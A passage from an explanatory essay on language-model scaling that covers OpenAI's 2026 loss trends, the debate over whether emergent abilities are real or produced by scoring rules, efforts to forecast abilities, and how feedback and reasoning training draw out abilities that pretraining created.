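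The factor of seven is less certain than the rapid fall in loss in 2026. It is based on 13 points, and the first line averages over two very different periods. That line falls by 0.022 a year from late 2022 to February 2026, or about 0.07 in total, which is roughly how much GPT-4 alone gained over GPT-3.5. Most of the line's slope therefore comes from that early step, and there was hardly any progress for a long time afterwards.

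gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argued that the break is mostly a matter of catching up. On this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its researchers kept finding improvements. The company's president, Greg Brockman, had described a model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. That is close to METR's breakpoint. Between Spud and GPT-6.2 there were perhaps five or six months, long enough for another large run, which usually takes three or four. gw didn't claim that this was certainly true, only that METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

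OpenAI's own explanation is similar. Pachocki attributed the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and to a lesser extent to automation, though AI had already made meaningful contributions to designing the most recent models. OpenAI hasn't published the figures outsiders would need to check this, such as the compute used in each run.

The next few models should help to show whether the recent fast fall in loss came from OpenAI catching up on a backlog of old research. If it did, the fall should slow once the backlog is used up, to about the 0.041 a year averaged from GPT-4 to GPT-6.2. At that rate, the loss would take about a year and a half to get from 0.761 to 0.70. At METR's recent rate, it would take less than five months. A fast fall that continued well beyond 2026 would be hard to explain by old research alone.

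The researcher Sebastian Raschka saw the series as confirmation from inside a closed company that pretraining had not reached the limit many had suspected during the flat years (*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, 2026). This follows from the figures whichever explanation of the acceleration is right. A lower loss also doesn't always require an enormous run. Jared Kaplan, the first author of the 2020 scaling laws and now chief science officer of Anthropic, replied to Pachocki with his own company's falling loss curve. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train.

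Indices of overall ability have not broken from their trend in the same way. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a hypothesis that METR put forward in December. Under this hypothesis, the gap would arise because models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, which a base model's loss doesn't capture.

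### Doubts about the measurements

If the series doesn't correct for the change of tokenizer after GPT-4, the loss may have fallen more during the flat stretch than the series shows. Suppose the new tokenizer cuts the test code into 3% fewer tokens. A model that predicted the whole text as well as GPT-4 would then have the same total loss spread over fewer tokens, so its loss per token would be 0.913/0.97, or 0.941. A model with a reported loss of 0.904 would have improved by 0.037 rather than 0.009. The 3% is invented, but even a small change in the number of tokens matters when the differences are this small. The same error could not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokenizer again.

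*The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, by Jessica Taylor and Vie McCoy, presents a correction for these differences. A simpler remedy is to divide the total loss by the number of bytes in the text instead of the number of tokens, since the byte count is the same for every model. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, has suggested that companies report this figure.

The test set is also small, as OpenAI acknowledges. The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which thezvi thinks is unlikely but possible. A small test set makes each model's loss less certain, but all the models predict the same text, so an unusually hard file raises all their losses together. The differences between models are therefore more reliable than the individual values.

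Measuring loss repeatedly on one kind of text has another weakness. If OpenAI trained its newer models on more code, or on code more like its own, the loss on this test would fall faster than the loss on ordinary prose. Some evidence from open models suggests that the choice of text matters less than one might fear. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, found that among models with the same base loss, ability still rose about half as fast as it did among the best open models. The result was similar for code, web pages and mixed training text, but Ivanov doubted how far it would carry over to closed models.

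Microsoft's loss of 0.819 on the same test set is the closest thing to an outside check. Suleyman placed it in the same range as the loss of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. A second company, with its own training run, has therefore reached a loss well below those of OpenAI's models from 2023 to 2025. This makes it less likely that the low losses of 2026 come from some peculiarity of OpenAI's training data, though it can't confirm when the loss fell or how steeply.

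## Whether new abilities appear suddenly

OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss because loss falls smoothly as compute grows. Scores on particular tasks often don't improve as smoothly. They can stay no better than guessing through several model sizes and then rise steeply at the next. When this happens, the scores of today's models are a poor guide to what the next model can do.

People who call such a rise sudden may mean that the curve has a sharp bend, that nobody could have forecast it from smaller models, or that nobody had thought to test for the ability before it appeared. These are separate claims, because a smooth curve can still be hard to forecast, and an ability can grow slowly for years while nobody measures it.

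### Two curves from GPT-3

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) call an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so it could not have been predicted by extending the trend in the smaller models' scores. They collected dozens of examples from several companies' models.

One example is arithmetic with numbers of up to three digits, where versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters scored close to zero. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) describes what appears to be the same curve, with accuracy of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion. Another example is the MMLU exam questions, on which versions with up to 13 billion parameters scored at chance and the 175-billion version scored 43.9%. OpenAI trained no version between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so neither curve shows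 whether the rise was abrupt or spread over that range.

The size at which an ability appears also varies from one family of models to another. Google's LaMDA needed 68 billion parameters for the same arithmetic. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, Google's PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 with 175 billion and LaMDA with 137 billion did not. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested UnifiedQA, a model further trained on other sets of questions and answers. With only 11 billion parameters, it scored 48.9% on MMLU, higher than the largest GPT-3. A network of that size can evidently learn to answer exam questions, although the smaller versions of GPT-3 did not.

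A flat curve can also lead researchers to the wrong explanation. At every size, GPT-3 stayed near chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Brown and colleagues thought its left-to-right design might be the cause and suggested trying a network that processes text in both directions. PaLM, which also had a left-to-right design, later beat chance with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute.

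### How a scoring rule can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Arithmetic tests usually give a point only if the whole answer is right. Suppose a model gets each token of an answer right with probability *p*, and that errors on different tokens are independent. If *L* is the loss per token on the answer, the probability of getting all *n* tokens right is

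$$p^{\,n} = e^{-nL}$$

For a ten-token answer, this gives:

| Chance of getting a token right | Loss per token | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.65 | 0.43 | 3.5 | 1.3% |
| 0.80 | 0.22 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 60% |

From each row to the next, the chance of getting a token right rises by 0.15, and the average answer has 1.5 fewer wrong tokens. The score for whole answers hardly changes at first, then rises 49 points in the last step.

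A short test can hide early progress. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right has a 90% chance of scoring zero on 100 questions. Multiple-choice tests have a similar effect, because a model gets the point only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Raising the right option's probability from 5% to 20% may earn nothing, and a further increase to 30% may earn the full point.

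Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument by having four sizes of GPT-3, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. When only fully correct answers earned a point, scores on longer answers seemed to jump as the models got larger. The researchers then re-scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer, and the scores improved smoothly with size. When they returned to scoring only fully correct answers but used many more problems, even the smallest model did better than chance, and accuracy fell with the length of the answer roughly as the formula predicts.

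Schaeffer and colleagues couldn't run other companies' models, so they looked at published BIG-Bench results. More than 92% of the jumps that another researcher had identified by hand occurred under two scoring rules, one for multiple-choice questions and one that requires an exact match. On tasks where LaMDA's multiple-choice score jumped, its score improved smoothly under a rule that takes into account the probability it gave each answer. They also created jumps on purpose. A family of small image-recognition networks improved steadily at classifying single images, but seemed to gain the ability suddenly when a network got credit only for classifying every image in a group correctly.

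The image experiment proves that a scoring rule alone can produce a jump. The evidence that this happened in language models is good for arithmetic but less complete elsewhere. The GPT-3 curves have only four points, with a 26-fold gap in model size between the last two. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench results used those two rules, because common rules will account for many of the jumps whatever causes them. The paper says that language models may still have emergent abilities and claims only that the reported ones were likely a mirage.

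### Why the scoring argument doesn't settle the matter

Jason Wei, the first author of the 2022 paper, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that for many tasks the whole answer has to be right. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and 37 is no use to them. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Koyejo's opposing view that a model that answers 376 to 100 + 278 is plainly closer to being able to add than one that answers −9.34. Both points are right, because partial credit measures a model's progress toward an ability that may not show up in exact scores until the model is good enough to use.

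Windows on Theory's *Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares this to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jumps get steadily higher with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises from almost zero to almost 100% within a short time. Many useful tasks are like the hurdle, especially those with a long chain of reasoning in which one mistake ruins the result. Researchers know the steps in arithmetic and can score them separately, but they may not know how to break a harder task into steps until somebody has solved it.

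The scoring argument also assumes that the loss on the task itself falls smoothly. Scaling laws show this only for the average loss over a large body of text, and that average can fall smoothly even if the loss on one kind of problem drops all at once, as in Michaud and colleagues' quanta account. So the argument has to be checked task by task. Wei and colleagues did this for six BIG-Bench tasks and found that the loss improved even among small models whose scores were still near chance, which supports Schaeffer and colleagues. But on one of the six tasks, converting phonetic symbols into ordinary spelling, the loss itself had a large kink.

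Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, compared models' test scores with their loss instead of their size. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, saved a copy of each about every 43 billion tokens, and gave every copy 12 tests. Copies with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. On eight tests, including trivia and reading comprehension, scores rose from the start as the loss fell. The other four were MMLU and a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the GSM8K word problems and their Chinese translation. On these, all three models scored about as well as guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores rose.

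To see whether the scoring rule was responsible, the researchers re-scored the two exams by the probability that the model gave to the right option. The bend stayed in the same place. They also tried the Brier score, the smooth rule that had removed LaMDA's jumps. For each question it adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others, so lower is better:

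$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j}\,(y_{ij} - \hat{y}_{ij})^2$$

The Brier score improved before the loss reached 2.2, but that improvement was not evidence of knowledge. A model that gives each of four options 25% has a Brier score of 0.75. One that always gives the first option 70% and the others 10% each averages 1.02, if the right answers are spread evenly over the four positions. It can therefore improve from 1.02 to 0.75 by evening out its probabilities, without learning any answers. Du and colleagues found that the models did no better than 0.75 until their loss fell below 2.2. LaMDA's smooth Brier curves are weaker evidence for the same reason, unless its scores were already better than equal probabilities would give.

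A threshold in loss also produces one in size. If the loss of a model with *N* parameters is $L_\infty + (N_0/N)^{\alpha}$, and an ability appears when the loss falls below η, the smallest model with that ability has

$$N = N_0\,(\eta - L_\infty)^{-1/\alpha}$$

parameters. This would explain the flat stretches that Wei and colleagues found, and also why a smaller model trained on more text can have an ability that a larger one lacks. The bends in these experiments were mild, however. Once past the threshold the scores rose gradually, so a developer who tested many copies during training would have seen the ability coming in. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this text and tokenizer and can't be compared with the loss levels that OpenAI has linked to abilities of its own models.

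### The forecast for HumanEval

Before it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI registered a forecast of how well the model would write the short Python functions in the HumanEval test. It based the forecast on models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Each of these models attempted every problem many times, and OpenAI recorded its pass rate, the share of attempts that worked. It then fitted the curve

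$$-\,\text{average of } \ln(\text{pass rate}) = \alpha\, C^{-k}$$

where *C* is training compute, α and *k* are positive constants, and the average is over a group of problems. The logarithm makes early progress visible. A model that improves from one success in a thousand attempts to one in a hundred would still look like a failure on an ordinary test, but the left side of the formula falls from 6.9 to 4.6.

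Suppose a small model has a typical pass rate of 1%, so the left side is 4.6, and each tenfold increase in compute multiplies this number by 0.6. With a thousand times the compute, the left side would be 4.6 × 0.6³, or about 1.0, which is a pass rate of 37%. These numbers are invented, but they show how one smooth curve can forecast a rise from near failure to moderate success.

OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the other 149 into six groups by how well smaller models had done on them. The forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate. OpenAI reported that the forecasts for four of the other five groups were almost as accurate, and that GPT-4 did worse than forecast on the easiest group.

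This was an all-or-nothing test, since a function had to pass every check, yet OpenAI forecast the results across a thousandfold increase in compute. That is good evidence against the view that abilities are unpredictable in general. But the method requires every model in the fit to solve every problem at least once in many attempts. It can't be used on problems that small models never solve, which is the case in which an ability would count as emergent. OpenAI assumed that the hardest problems follow the same law, but had no way to measure their pass rates in small models. It published no such forecast for the bar exam or the other exams.

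### Tasks on which larger models did worse

On a few tasks, scores fall as models grow, which researchers call inverse scaling. To find more of these tasks, the organisers of the Inverse Scaling Prize offered up to $100,000 for a single one, according to *Inverse Scaling* (2023). Contestants submitted a set of questions along with results from several sizes of GPT-3.

One of the tasks was hindsight neglect. A typical question describes a person who takes a bet with a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $5, and wins. The model has to say whether taking the bet was the right decision. It wasn't, because the bet loses $89.50 on average. In all the worked examples in the prompt, however, good bets win and bad bets lose. A model that looks only at the outcome will therefore get every example right and the real question wrong.

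Accuracy on this task fell as the GPT-3 models got larger, then rose with GPT-4. Extrapolating from the GPT-3 results would have predicted a further decline. A plausible explanation is that the smallest models detected no pattern, the middle ones followed the misleading pattern in the examples, and GPT-4 could calculate the value of the bet. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) gives a similar explanation for the prize tasks as a whole, in which larger models can use their extra capacity to follow misleading signals or imitate undesirable patterns.

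Such reversals are fairly common. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) found that on six of 11 prize tasks, scores that had fallen with size rose again in large enough models. On all the tasks where scores still fell, adding one worked example to the prompt made the trend flat or U-shaped. Wei regards these curves as some of the best evidence for emergence, and they are hard to explain as an effect of scoring. A different scoring rule can make an improvement look more sudden or more gradual, but if a larger model gives the right answer less probability than a smaller one does, a smooth score will fall too.

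### Later attempts to forecast abilities

Since GPT-4, researchers have tried several ways of forecasting scores from smaller models, with mixed results. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reanalyzed published data to see how often a task score, suitably transformed, follows a straight line as the pretraining loss falls. The fit was close in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could also alter the trend completely.

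Multiple-choice tests are part of what makes new abilities hard to predict. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the probability that models place on the wrong options. A model that gives the right option a 30% probability answers correctly if the three wrong options get a little over 23% each, but wrongly if one of them gets 40%. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting how probability is divided among the wrong options as well as how much the right one gets.

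Forecasts are more successful under controlled conditions. When a developer changes only the amount of compute, accuracy often follows a simple power law, according to *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026), but models trained in different ways often depart from it. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes a method that predicts the loss on one collection of text from the loss on another, for models with up to about 20 times the compute of those used in the fit. It also cites a correlation of about −0.95 between loss per character and test scores across 31 models and 12 benchmarks. Even a relationship this strong across many models and tests can give a poor forecast for one new ability.

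*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) covers a case that the HumanEval method leaves out, where current models still perform at chance. The researchers trained weaker models further on examples of the task and found that the ability then appeared at a lower level of general capability, and at a still lower level with more examples. By measuring how this level depends on the number of examples, they could estimate the level at which the ability would appear in a model given only a few examples in its prompt. UnifiedQA's result on MMLU is an earlier sign of the same effect. A developer can use this method only for an ability that it can name and has training examples for. Such examples may be hard to find for dangerous abilities, which were part of the researchers' motivation.

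Another approach is to look inside the network for a part that an ability depends on. Induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, normally need a previous-token head to form first. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small transformers that had identical settings but acquired the induction ability at different times. The order in which their previous-token heads formed almost perfectly predicted the order in which the models acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The warning typically came 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training run. Howe then designed an artificial language in which a previous-token head is useful by itself, and blocked the models from developing the induction ability. A rule based only on the previous-token head gave a false alarm in all ten runs, while a rule that also checked for other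 parts of the mechanism gave none. So far this approach works only for small models and for abilities whose mechanism researchers already understand, which excludes abilities such as proving a theorem.

The 30 models differed in timing despite identical settings, and chance can also decide whether a model gets an ability at all. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) studied Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten versions of each size that started from different random parameters. It builds on earlier work showing that, on many tasks, some models of a given size solve the task reliably while the rest fail completely. Larger models are more likely to succeed. Within a training run, a model improved sharply when it learned the attention patterns that the task needs.

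Luck in training is another possible cause of a jump, besides the scoring rule. Suppose 20% of models succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the one after. The average over many models rises smoothly, but a company that trains one model of each size might see the first two fail and the third succeed. For such an ability, even a perfect method could forecast only the probability that the next model will have it. Nobody has shown that luck matters this much in models as large as GPT-4, and training ten of them to find out would be extremely expensive.

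### Abilities that nobody had tested for

All these methods require a test, and many of GPT-3's abilities had no test when OpenAI released it. Hendrycks and colleagues published MMLU four months later, so nobody could have forecast GPT-3's score on it, even if scores rose smoothly. The same will be true of any ability that current benchmarks don't measure. Wei and colleagues pointed out that nobody chooses the tasks a model learns in pretraining, and that researchers probably don't know everything existing models can do. They expected the next surprises to come from tasks on which all models still failed, including dozens in BIG-Bench, and warned that harmful abilities could appear in the same way.

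*Large Language Models and Emergence* notes that several studies call an ability, such as legal reasoning or drawing analogies, emergent simply because nobody trained the model for it. An ability can be emergent in this sense without appearing suddenly. GPT-3's trivia scores rose fairly steadily with model size, even though OpenAI never trained it specifically to answer trivia questions.

An ability can go unnoticed because nobody has tried the right prompt, as well as because nobody has tested for it. Wei and colleagues' list of emergent abilities includes reasoning step by step when given a plain instruction and no worked examples. They date its discovery to 2022 and attribute it to GPT-3 at its full size of 175 billion parameters, which OpenAI had reached two years earlier. The researchers found the ability by changing the prompt and did not need a larger model.

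## How training after pretraining draws abilities out

A base model can have abilities, such as GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning, that its ordinary answers don't show. Training after pretraining can get the model to use such abilities without a special prompt, or it can teach the model something new. OpenAI did both on the way from GPT-3 to GPT-4.

### Codex

The first large step was Codex in 2021. Chen and colleagues took GPT models with up to 12 billion parameters and continued next-token training on 159 gigabytes of Python files from the code-sharing site GitHub. This second round covered 100 billion tokens, a third as many as GPT-3's pretraining. The largest Codex solved 28.8% of the HumanEval problems, while the GPT-3 models solved none.

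This ability seems to have come mostly from the new code. Starting from GPT-3's parameters made training faster, but the finished model was no better than one that started from random parameters. If the code had only brought out a skill GPT-3 already had, the model that started from random parameters should have been worse.

Chen and colleagues then trained Codex further on correct, self-contained functions like those in the test, which raised its score to 37.7%. They also found that the original Codex solved just over 70% of the problems at least once in 100 attempts. Since it could solve most of the problems even though most of its attempts failed, training could improve its score a lot by making correct programs more likely.

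According to OpenAI's documentation, the GPT-3.5 models were trained from the start on a mixture of prose and code. Some of their lead over GPT-3 in programming therefore comes from pretraining on different text.

### InstructGPT

When OpenAI asked GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it continued with more requests of the same kind, such as explaining gravity to a six-year-old. As a prediction this is reasonable, because such a line could easily come from a list of exercises. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that answers the request. About 40 contractors supplied the human judgement, in three stages:

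1. They wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to predict those answers. This stage used about 13,000 prompts.
2. They ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt, for about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second network, the reward model, which gives any answer a score.
3. The model wrote answers to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely.

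The reward model learns from comparisons because people find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to give each a consistent mark. If it gives answers A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, its estimate of the probability that a person prefers A is

$$P(\text{A preferred}) = \sigma(r_A - r_B)$$

with the same S-shaped function σ as in the capability index. A lead of one point corresponds to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%.

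The reward model makes mistakes, and a model trained only to please it may end up writing strange text that happens to score well. In the third stage the researchers therefore subtracted a penalty for moving away from the model of the first stage. With $\pi(y)$ for the new model's probability of writing answer *y* and $\pi_0(y)$ for the first-stage model's, the quantity to maximise is, on average,

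$$r(y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where β sets the size of the penalty. Even so, scores fell on some older tests, including reading comprehension and translation from French. Mixing in ordinary next-token prediction during the third stage recovered most of the loss.

The contractors preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with a carefully written few-shot prompt 71% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the full GPT-3, which has 135 times as many parameters.

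That last result concerns the kind of request OpenAI's customers were sending, such as drafting or rewriting a text, where a model that doesn't follow the request is useless however many facts it has learned. The small model can't have caught up in knowledge. Before any feedback training, a GPT-3 of that size answered less than a third as many trivia questions correctly as the largest, and a few tens of thousands of prompts don't contain the missing facts.

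The first and third stages of training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the compute used to pretrain GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although about 96% of the training prompts were in English and few involved programming. The feedback must have taught it mainly to do what the user asks, using languages and facts it had learned in pretraining. In late 2022, OpenAI used much the same method, with conversations added, to make ChatGPT from a GPT-3.5 model.

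### GPT-4 before and after feedback training

OpenAI measured the effect on exams by giving the multiple-choice parts of 28 tests to GPT-4 both before and after its training on human feedback. The average was 73.7% before and 74.0% after. Some individual exams changed a good deal in one direction or the other:

| Exam | Questions | Base model | After feedback training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 58.3% | 71.7% |
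| AMC 12 mathematics contest | 25 | 20.0% | 32.0% |
| LSAT | 100 | 67.0% | 72.0% |
| Medical Knowledge Self-Assessment Program | 1,080 | 77.9% | 74.7% |
| AP Calculus BC | 45 | 66.7% | 57.8% |
| AP Microeconomics | 30 | 90.0% | 76.7% |

Most of these changes are only a few questions. GPT-4 gained three on the AMC 12 and lost four in microeconomics, which could easily be chance. Its score on the medical test, which is much longer, fell by about 3 points. Nothing in the results suggests that the feedback added to what GPT-4 knew about the exam subjects.

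The prompts included worked examples that showed the base model what kind of answer to give, so this comparison is fairer to it than everyday use would be. OpenAI did not make the same comparison for written answers, where the plain instructions favoured the model trained to follow them. The near-equal averages show that feedback training left GPT-4's exam knowledge about the same, but they don't measure how much easier it made that knowledge to use.

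TruthfulQA, a test of questions that have a popular but false answer, gave a different result. The GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5, but after feedback training GPT-4 did much better. For example, the trained model answered that you can teach an old dog new tricks. The proverb that you can't is more common in text, so a model that predicts likely text may repeat it even if it has also learned that old dogs can be trained. Feedback training can make the model less likely to repeat the proverb without adding facts about dogs. OpenAI did not check whether the feedback data contained questions from this test, so some of the gain may come from training on them.

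Feedback training also worsened GPT-4's calibration, the match between its confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it gives an answer a probability of 70%. On part of MMLU, the average gap between the model's probabilities and its accuracy rose from 0.7 percentage points in the base model to 7.4 after feedback training.

A likely reason is that the two kinds of training favour different probabilities. Take a question with two options, where the evidence makes the first one 70% likely to be right, and let *q* be the probability that the model gives it. The expected loss in pretraining and the expected reward for right answers are

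$$\text{loss} = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln(1-q), \qquad \text{reward} = 0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

Pretraining favours accurate probabilities because the loss is lowest at *q* = 0.7, but the reward is highest at *q* = 1, so reward training pushes the model to choose the first option every time. GPT-4's reward depended on people's preferences as well as on correctness, and a penalty like InstructGPT's would limit how far the model shifts, but training still pushes it towards its best answer. A model that concentrates on its best answer gives fewer wrong answers, but its probabilities show less about how uncertain it is.

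### How reasoning models are trained

Pachocki of OpenAI describes post-training in general as drawing out abilities that pretraining has already created. On this account, reasoning models exist because GPT-4 turned out to be good at using written-out reasoning, and OpenAI then trained models specifically for that skill.

OpenAI released o1, the first of its reasoning models, in September 2024. A base model learns to write out reasoning from human text, which mostly records finished arguments and leaves out the false starts. With reinforcement learning, the model instead practises on problems whose answers a program can check, such as a mathematics problem with a known result or a programming task with tests. The training makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in successful attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in failed ones.

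OpenAI published little about o1's training, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each problem the model writes a group of solutions, and each solution *i* gets a reward $r_i$, mainly for a correct final answer. The training then changes the probability of each solution in proportion to its advantage over the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}$$

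If 4 of 16 solutions are correct and earn a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct solution has an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs a starting model that sometimes succeeds, which may be why it became practical only once base models were good at written-out reasoning.

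DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to a base model without first showing it any example solutions. The model's accuracy on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its solutions grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and it began to check its own work and try other approaches. Nobody rewarded those habits directly, so they must have spread because solutions containing them were more often correct.

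OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares o1 with GPT-4o, the company's main model at the time:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, one attempt per problem | 12% | 74% |
| Codeforces programming contests, rating | 808 | 1,673 |

On the AIME, o1's score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts. Its accuracy improved steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to reason before answering. Older exams such as MMLU had too little room left to show such a large gain. GPT-4o already scored 88.7% on MMLU, and the newsletter Understanding AI puts the highest realistic score at about 93% because roughly 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

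The improvement was also uneven. In blind comparisons, people strongly preferred an early version of o1 to GPT-4o for mathematics, programming and data analysis, but not for some writing tasks. A program can check a sum or software much more easily than it can assess an essay, so this kind of training helped less with writing.

### Whether reasoning training adds anything new

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) disputed that going from 12% to 74% reflects a new ability. They asked whether the base model could already solve the same problems given enough attempts.

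Their measure was pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem is correct. Chen and colleagues had introduced the usual way of estimating it in the Codex paper. If a model makes *n* attempts and *c* of them are correct, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the probability that *k* attempts, drawn at random from the *n*, are all wrong. One minus the fraction is the probability that at least one is right. With *k* = 1, this is ordinary accuracy. With a large *k*, it measures how many problems the model can solve at all.

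Yue and colleagues compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning, on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems when the models had only a few attempts at each one. With more attempts, up to 1,024 on some tests, the base models caught up and usually overtook them. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the base model solved every problem that the trained model solved, plus another 13% of the test.

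Training can raise accuracy while lowering pass@k. In an invented example, the base model succeeds on 30% of its attempts at the easier half of a set of problems and 2% of its attempts at the harder half. Training raises the first rate to 80% but lowers the second to zero, because the model comes to use one style of solution that doesn't work for the hard problems.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
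|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 40% |
| 10 | 58% | 50% |
| 100 | 93% | 50% |

The trained model is better for a user who wants a single answer, although it can solve fewer problems. Yue and colleagues also found that the base models already gave the trained models' solutions a high probability. By contrast, training a small model to imitate a stronger model's solutions raised pass@k even for large *k*.

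There is a theoretical reason to expect this. If training perfectly maximised the reward minus the penalty used for InstructGPT, each answer's new probability would be

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

With a reward of 1 for correct answers, 0 for wrong ones and β = 0.2, the odds of a correct answer rise by a factor of *e*⁵, or about 148. If the model solved a problem on 1% of attempts before training, it solves it on 60% afterward. A success rate of one in a million rises to about one in 6,700, and a success rate of zero stays at zero.

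One objection is that some of the right answers may be lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by reading solutions to some of the hardest problems, and found valid reasoning for most of them. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) counted an attempt only if both the answer and the reasoning were correct. By this measure, the trained model stayed ahead of the base model on recent AIME problems at every *k* they tested. However, another language model judged the reasoning, so the result depends on how well it could spot a flawed argument.

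A second objection is that the training was too short. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) at the chip company Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of problems. On some logic puzzles, the starting model failed however many attempts it had, while the trained model succeeded. On some mathematics tests, though, the trained model lost its advantage at large *k*, much as Yue and colleagues had found. The largest gains came on tasks where the starting model was weakest.

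This seems to conflict with the formula because the formula treats each problem separately. A real network uses the same parameters for all problems, so what it learns from those it can sometimes solve may help with those it never could. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* by teaching a model a set of invented operations on strings of letters, one at a time. They then used reinforcement learning on tasks that applied two of the operations in a row. The model also got better at longer combinations, which it had never practised. It had learned to combine operations it already knew from earlier training.

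Another result supports Yue and colleagues. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) rewarded a model from the Chinese Qwen family at random, whether or not its answers were right. Its score on a mathematics test still rose by about 21 points, compared with 29 points when correct answers were rewarded. Random rewards can't teach mathematics, so the training must have increased the model's use of some helpful habit it already had. The same rewards did little for models from two other families. Many studies on both sides of this dispute used Qwen models, so their results may not hold for other models.

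Pass@k also makes less difference in practice as tasks get longer. If a proof has 500 steps and a base model gets each step right 95% of the time, it would complete the whole proof about seven times in a trillion attempts, so no practical number of attempts would produce it. If training raises the model's reliability to 99.9% per step, it would succeed 61% of the time. A strict supporter of the elicitation view could still say that training added nothing new, because every step was already well within the base model's reach.

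There is good evidence that short runs of reinforcement learning on small models mostly raise the probability of solutions the model could already produce. The evidence is weaker for the largest reasoning models, whose base models aren't public and whose training is much longer. OpenAI reported using about ten times as much training compute for o3 as for its predecessor, o1.

### Equal loss, different ability

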